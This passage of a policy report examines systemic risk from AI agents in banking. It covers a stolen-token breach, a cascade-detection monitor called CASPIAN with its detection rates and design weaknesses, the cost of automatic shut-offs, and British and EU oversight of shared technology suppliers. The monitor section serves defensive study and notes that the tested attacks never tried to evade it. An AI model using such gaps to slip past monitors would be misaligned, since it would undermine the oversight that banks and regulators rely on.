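A theft the following month shows how widely harm can spread through an agent's permissions, although people caused it. Thieves stole access tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chat agent that many companies connect to their customer records, and used them between 8 and 18 August to copy data from possibly more than 700 organizations. The companies that ran the systems cancelled all the tokens on 20 August, two days after the known thefts ended.

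*CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) describes software designed to detect cascades while they are still spreading. After each turn, the software estimates how much one agent's activity helps to predict what another does next, beyond what the second agent's own history predicts. It makes separate estimates for messages, shared memory, tools and executed actions, then combines them into a matrix with a row and a column for each agent.

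The software then calculates the matrix's two largest singular values, λ₁ and λ₂, which measure the strongest and second-strongest patterns of influence in the group. In ordinary work, one pattern usually dominates. In a cascade, influence grows and starts to circulate along several routes, so λ₂ catches up with λ₁. The software tracks this through the gap

g = 1 − λ₂/λ₁

It issues a first warning when λ₁ and the sum of the two values rise while g shrinks. It declares a cascade at once if at least one route through the group is strong along its whole length and if the influence has also changed abruptly or spread across several channels. Otherwise, it checks whether the warning persists over a window of 1/g turns, rounded up.

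Two details of this design could cause problems. The window lengthens as the gap shrinks, from two turns at a gap of 0.5 to ten at 0.1, so when the software cannot decide at once, it waits longest for the most closely connected groups. The published test for an abrupt change also adds nothing to the first warning. It compares the relative rise in λ₂/λ₁ with the absolute rise, and the relative rise is always larger when the ratio is below 1, as it normally is.

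Even so, the results are much better than those of earlier methods. Venkatesh and colleagues ran 727 scenarios from two benchmarks, including 558 attacks, on four agent frameworks. The software caught 79% of the attacks when set to raise false alarms in 5% of harmless runs. It caught 63% to 83% within five turns, depending on the framework and the type of attack. On average, it confirmed cascades 1.5 to 2.7 turns after they began. In one framework, it caught 87% of attacks, compared with 71% for a language model that read the complete record afterwards and 28% to 36% for filters that check messages one at a time. Its overall detection rate fell from 79% to 61% when it had access only to the messages, so a bank should also record what its agents store and do.

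The software also identifies the agent where the cascade started, which would help a bank decide what to switch off. It was right about this agent in 73% to 86% of cases, but it correctly identified the origin, the main amplifier and the main relay together in only 33% to 51%.

All the cascades in these tests came from deliberate attacks, and none of the attackers tried to evade this monitor. A cascade caused by a faulty vendor update might look different. The monitor also needs detailed records from every agent, and the payments bank has none from inside its vendor's system. A delay of two or three turns may be too long if an agent can send an irrevocable payment in a single turn.

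### The cost of stopping

False alarms are a bigger obstacle to automatic shut-offs. Suppose a bank's agents carry out 1,000 joint tasks a day, and one of them turns into a cascade. With a 79% detection rate and 5% false alarms, the bank can expect about 50 false alarms a day and 0.8 real ones, so only 1.6% of alarms are genuine. If stopping costs S and prevents a loss of H when the alarm is real, an automatic stop is worthwhile only if

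0.016 × H > S

A stop would be justified only if it prevented a loss more than about 60 times its cost. This rules out switching off the release agent at every alarm, because staff would need 33 hours to review the agent's whole daily workload. But a small precaution, such as delaying the affected payment by ten minutes while someone looks at it, could easily meet that threshold.

The cost also depends on which agent the bank stops. On the morning of the vendor's update, the release agent was already holding too many payments, and switching it off without a substitute would have stopped the rest too. Stopping the liquidity agent would have prevented the shortage at a cost of about $11,000, one night's interest on $100 million at 4%. If the scores had been too low, the bank would have needed to stop releases but could have let the lending continue.

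A bank therefore needs several partial stops:

| Warning sign | First response | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Holds rise far above normal | Block overnight lending | Lost interest |
| Releases to new payees rise far above normal | Send those payments to staff | About an hour's work for ten reviewers on a normal day |
| Scores stop arriving, or their distribution jumps | Ignore the scores and use simple fixed rules | Some fraud and some late payments |

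All of these could act automatically within seconds, because a mistaken stop does limited harm and staff can reverse it. A checkpoint such as Singapore's SAFR design could apply the first two before the money moves. Switching off the release agent completely should probably remain a human decision, but staff need written permission to do it before they find the cause.

The bank should also practise the restart. AWS had tested its systems at large scale, but is now building further tests for the recovery process that collapsed in October 2025. The payments bank would start its test with a full queue of held payments and customers resending them, then check that the backlog shrinks when the release agent is switched back on.

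## Who can test across company boundaries?

The payments bank can practise its own restart, but it cannot make its vendor, its customers or other banks take part. Each company can validate its own agents, yet none of them sees the whole network. Suppose fifty banks buy fraud scores from the same vendor, and each plans to borrow up to $40 million from the others if it runs short of cash. Each plan looks sound on its own. But if the vendor released a faulty update, all fifty might run short on the same afternoon and try to borrow up to $2 billion in total from one another. The vendor knows which banks use its scores but not how they manage their cash, and each bank knows only its own plan.

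### A control that is worth having but that nobody buys

Even a bank that knew about this danger might do too little, because it bears only part of the loss. Suppose a control costs $3 million and reduces expected losses by $2 million for the bank and $5 million for other companies. The control is worth having because it saves $7 million in total, but the bank wouldn't buy it because doing so would leave the bank $1 million worse off.

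The same thing happens when every bank has the same choice. Suppose each of six banks can pay $3 million for a control that saves it $2 million and saves each of the other five $1 million. If all six buy it, each saves $7 million, for a net gain of $4 million. A bank that then drops its control still saves $5 million from the others' controls and pays nothing, so its net gain rises to $5 million. Every bank has this reason to drop out, and if they all do, they gain nothing.

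A regulator could require the control, or the other banks could share its cost. Liability would also work, because a bank that had to compensate the others would count the full $7 million as its own saving. But liability rules for agents are unsettled. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the whole financial system, sees open questions about who is accountable and who pays when an agent's transaction goes wrong.

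These remedies also need at least a rough estimate of the $5 million. Nagaraj and Lee's compulsory minimum, for example, depends on how much each firm endangers the others. No firm can work that out from its own records, because the danger depends on how much cash the others hold and which vendors they use.

### The British argument over stress tests

British lawmakers and regulators have argued publicly about who should look for such dangers and how soon. The dispute began on 20 January 2026, when the House of Commons Treasury Committee published *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026). The committee accused regulators of a "wait and see" approach. It called on the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets, to run AI-specific stress tests. It also wanted the Treasury to bring the major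 AI and cloud providers under the critical third parties regime by the end of 2026. Under this regime, regulators oversee suppliers whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once.

The committee wanted the tests to prepare firms for market shocks set off by automated systems. Witnesses had warned the committee that British finance relies on a few American technology companies and that AI trading systems could amplify herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026). Meg Hillier, the committee's chair, said she was not confident the financial system was ready for a major AI incident.

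Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, replied on 1 April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). She rejected the "wait and see" label and agreed that stress tests were valuable, but did not commit the Bank to a separate one for AI. The evidence suggested that firms were not yet using generative AI or agents in ways that threatened the system. The Bank was analysing scenarios first, so that its wider stress tests would cover a broad range of outcomes, and was working on adding AI to cyber and operational tests. It was also developing simulations with foreign authorities to find out when trading agents would herd.

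The Bank's order of work is reasonable, because a stress test needs a credible account of what the agents would do, and simulations can help provide one. But the committee has the better argument on timing. Breeden also expected the risks to grow, "potentially rapidly", and a test of the whole system can take more than a year. If the Bank starts only when agents have become common, it will get the results late.

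The Treasury and the FCA relied mainly on existing rules, according to a summary by the law-firm blog Regulation Tomorrow (2026). The Treasury replied that firms must already manage the risks of their technology, and that it expected to make its first decisions on critical suppliers during the year. The FCA pointed to its work with industry, its guidance on how current rules apply to AI, and a "Supercharged Sandbox" where firms can test AI on realistic data.

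In October the FCA told the committee that it was not seeking new powers over AI for now. It also published examples of good and poor practice and said firms must stress-test their AI systems and plan for failure, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). This leaves the testing to individual firms, which have little reason to look for losses that fall on others.

### What the Bank has done since

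The Bank's tone has changed since April. In June, Breeden said that its frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that a human could not realistically approve every action (FStech, *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*). The Financial Policy Committee wrote in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both individual agents and the interactions between them. It also warned that shared technologies and providers were tying financial firms more closely together.

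The committee still considers agent use limited in systemically important functions. In October the Bank and the FCA published a survey in which 105 firms answered the detailed questions. Of these, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy. These firms aren't a representative sample of the sector. But an agent like the one at the payments bank, which acts alone within a $250,000 limit, probably belongs in one of the first two groups, so agents of that general type are no longer rare.

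The Bank and its partners have also planned or run several exercises. Most appear in Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), where "frontier AI" means the most capable models.

| Exercise | When | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| Industry simulation | October 2026 | Disruption at a global cloud provider |
| Authorities' exercise | December 2026 | How authorities coordinate during simultaneous incidents involving frontier AI |
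| Cyber and operational resilience stress test | 2027 | How firms and the sector respond to disruption involving frontier AI and restore services |
| Project Logos, with the Bank for International Settlements | Under way | How AI agents behave as portfolio managers in simulated markets |

The 2027 test partly meets the Treasury Committee's request. However, it deals mainly with cyber incidents, while Project Logos deals with trading. The two might not cover a faulty update to a fraud score, because it involves no attacker and no trading. The Financial Policy Committee has asked the Bank and the FCA for further work on agents in payments, which may fill this gap.

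### A precedent for testing the whole system

The Bank already has a way to find out how firms' responses combine. In June 2023 it launched its first system-wide exploratory scenario, with about 50 participants, including banks, insurers, pension funds, hedge funds, other asset managers and clearing houses. They had to imagine a geopolitical shock that raised bond yields and lowered the prices of risky assets over ten working days.

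In the first round, each firm worked out its losses, how much cash it would need, and what it would buy, sell or borrow. The Bank combined the answers to see whether they were consistent and how the firms' actions would move the markets. It then used the results in a second round, so that firms could respond to the effects of one another's actions.

The Bank published its conclusions in November 2024. Some funds had counted on borrowing more against their government bonds than banks intended to lend in such a crisis. A stress test of a single fund could easily have missed this, because the fund would have used its own assumption about how much banks would lend. The exercise also suggested that the sterling corporate bond market could seize up, with many firms trying to sell and few willing to buy. The government bond market held up better, partly because pension funds had built larger reserves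 after a crisis in 2022.

The fifty banks that plan to borrow from one another would have the same problem as those funds, so a similar exercise could probably find it. One part would be easier with agents, because a test could run them and record what they did, whereas in 2023 the Bank had to rely on what people said they would do. Each firm could keep its agent on its own computers and connect it to a shared simulation of customers, payments and markets.

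Testing agents quickly enough would be harder. The first exercise took 17 months from launch to final report. A vendor that updates its agent every 30 days would release about 17 versions in that time, so the conclusions might apply to an agent that nobody uses any more. A system-wide test of agents would therefore need a part that the Bank could rerun with little effort after each major update.

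AI is one option for the Bank of England's next system-wide exercise, but the Bank has not decided, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). The current exercise examines private markets, such as loans by investment funds to companies, and should end in 2027. It includes a fall in the value of AI companies but does not test AI agents. If the next exercise starts after the current one ends and takes as long as the first, its results will arrive in mid-2028 at the earliest.

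### Regulators' powers over shared suppliers

A regulator that wants to test the vendor as well as the banks needs some authority over the vendor. Britain created such powers in 2023 but first used them in July 2026, when the Treasury designated the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties. The Bank of England and the FCA can now demand information from these companies, assess their resilience, and make and enforce rules for them, according to HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. The powers cover only services the financial system depends on, and banks remain responsible for managing their own suppliers.

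On 17 November the Treasury also designated BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 as critical third parties (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). Bottomline and Form3 supply payment technology, which brings the regime closer to the payments example, but none of the nine designated firms is a specialist developer of AI models. The Treasury Committee welcomed the July designations but warned that the government might also need to designate specific AI firms (Lewis Silkin, 2026, *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime*). With a few weeks left in 2026, the Treasury has met the committee's deadline for cloud providers but not for companies that mainly develop AI.

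The European Union has gone further in some respects. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep a register of their technology contracts and important subcontractors and give it to supervisors. European authorities use these registers to identify critical suppliers. They have designated 19, according to the National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System* (2026).

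DORA also requires larger or more important firms to undergo simulated cyberattacks on their live systems, normally at least every three years. If testing a supplier for one bank could harm the supplier's other customers, several financial firms can arrange a pooled test of that supplier, led by one of them. This is the closest existing rule to a joint test across company boundaries. It would need changes to suit the payments example, because it tests whether attackers can get in, and the vendor's faulty update did not involve an attacker.

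### The questions supervisors ask each bank

Supervisors can also learn about the network by questioning each bank. Euro zone supervisors want banks to map where they and their suppliers use AI, and to make sure they can switch systems off and restart them in a controlled way. One of Reuters' sources said some banks still had significant gaps in October. British supervisors are encouraging the largest banks to consider recovery systems that would be expensive but entirely separate from their main technology.

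American examiners ask whether banks can trace and audit an agent's decisions, and whether they use Chinese-developed models. Earlier in the year, they also asked who has the authority to intervene, which subcontractors a vendor relies on, and how the bank would leave that vendor after a safety breach, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. They were still gathering information and had not told banks what to do.

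The answers would be more useful if supervisors combined them. Suppose one bank buys its fraud scores from vendor A and another from vendor B, and both vendors use the same underlying model. Each bank's map shows a different supplier, so neither bank sees the overlap. A supervisor with both maps would see it only if the maps list the vendors' own suppliers in a consistent form. In the United States, the OCC's framework for examiners doesn't require a bank to add up even its own AI risks, so the answers may not be easy to combine.

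International standards could make the answers more consistent. The Financial Stability Board, chaired by the Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, has drawn up 12 practices for responsible AI adoption, which cover management oversight, model governance, testing and incident management. The practices are for financial institutions, and the board cannot force countries to adopt them. In September, Bailey argued that regulation was not the right place to start and that "understanding, testing and establishing credible points of intervention must come first", according to The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns*. But regulators may first need rules that let them get the vendor's information.

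### What vendors would have to disclose

For a joint test of the payments example, the vendor would have to disclose at least:

- which model its agent runs on, and who supplies it;
- which financial firms use the agent, and for what;
- when it plans to change the agent, with access to both versions for testing;
- which incidents and near misses it has had.

Critical suppliers in Britain already have some of these duties. They must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents to regulators, according to Verdict's *UK to regulate major cloud firms to boost financial system resilience* (2026). Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* (2026) adds that they must send incident reports to affected firms and may face reviews by outside experts. The FCA also plans to have the firms it regulates report significant AI failures and near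 misses. If a vendor reported a faulty update at 9 a.m. and forty banks reported backlogs by noon, a regulator receiving all the reports could connect them. Nobody today has a record of failures spreading between companies, but several years of such reports could provide one.

Early access to a new version would have helped the payments bank more than any incident report. Reporting duties don't give a bank that access, so it would still have to negotiate for it in the contract.

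Vendors can reasonably object that their models and customer lists are trade secrets, and that a list of weaknesses would help attackers. In the first system-wide exercise, firms gave their answers to the Bank, which published only combined results. Regulators could handle vendors' disclosures the same way. Vendors could also keep their code private if the agents stayed on their owners' computers during a test. But anyone who can send an agent enough test payments can work out which ones it lets through, so regulators would have to control who takes part.

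Cost is another objection. A large cloud company can afford a team to answer regulators' questions, but a small vendor may leave the market. Its customers would then move to larger companies, and more banks would depend on the same supplier. The Treasury limits this risk by designating only a few suppliers. However, a specialist vendor whose scores reach fifty banks might escape oversight because it seems too small to matter.

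Oversight can also create false comfort, since a bank may assume that regulators have approved a supplier because they oversee it. In an attempt to prevent this, Rachel Blake, the responsible minister, wrote in July that designation implies no judgment on "the quality, security or reliability" of a supplier's services, according to Beyond The Vote's *Correspondence from Economic Secretary to the Treasury on Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026). A joint test would need a similar warning, because it covers only the scenario and versions tested.

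Perhaps the most serious objection to shared tests is that they can push firms towards the same responses. Suppose that in one exercise the Bank praises a firm for stopping its overnight lending once a fifth of its payments were on hold. If all fifty banks copy the rule and each normally lends $100 million, one faulty update could remove $5 billion from the overnight market within minutes. Each bank would be better protected against running short of money, but the companies that borrow overnight would all lose their funding at once.

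Regulators can reduce this risk if they judge firms by outcome rather than method, give different firms different scenarios, and check whether firms' thresholds have clustered. They would need similar caution in building public policy goals into trading agents' objectives, a remedy Breeden mentions. If every agent received the same wording, that wording could become a common cause, as the shared warning did in the two-road experiment.
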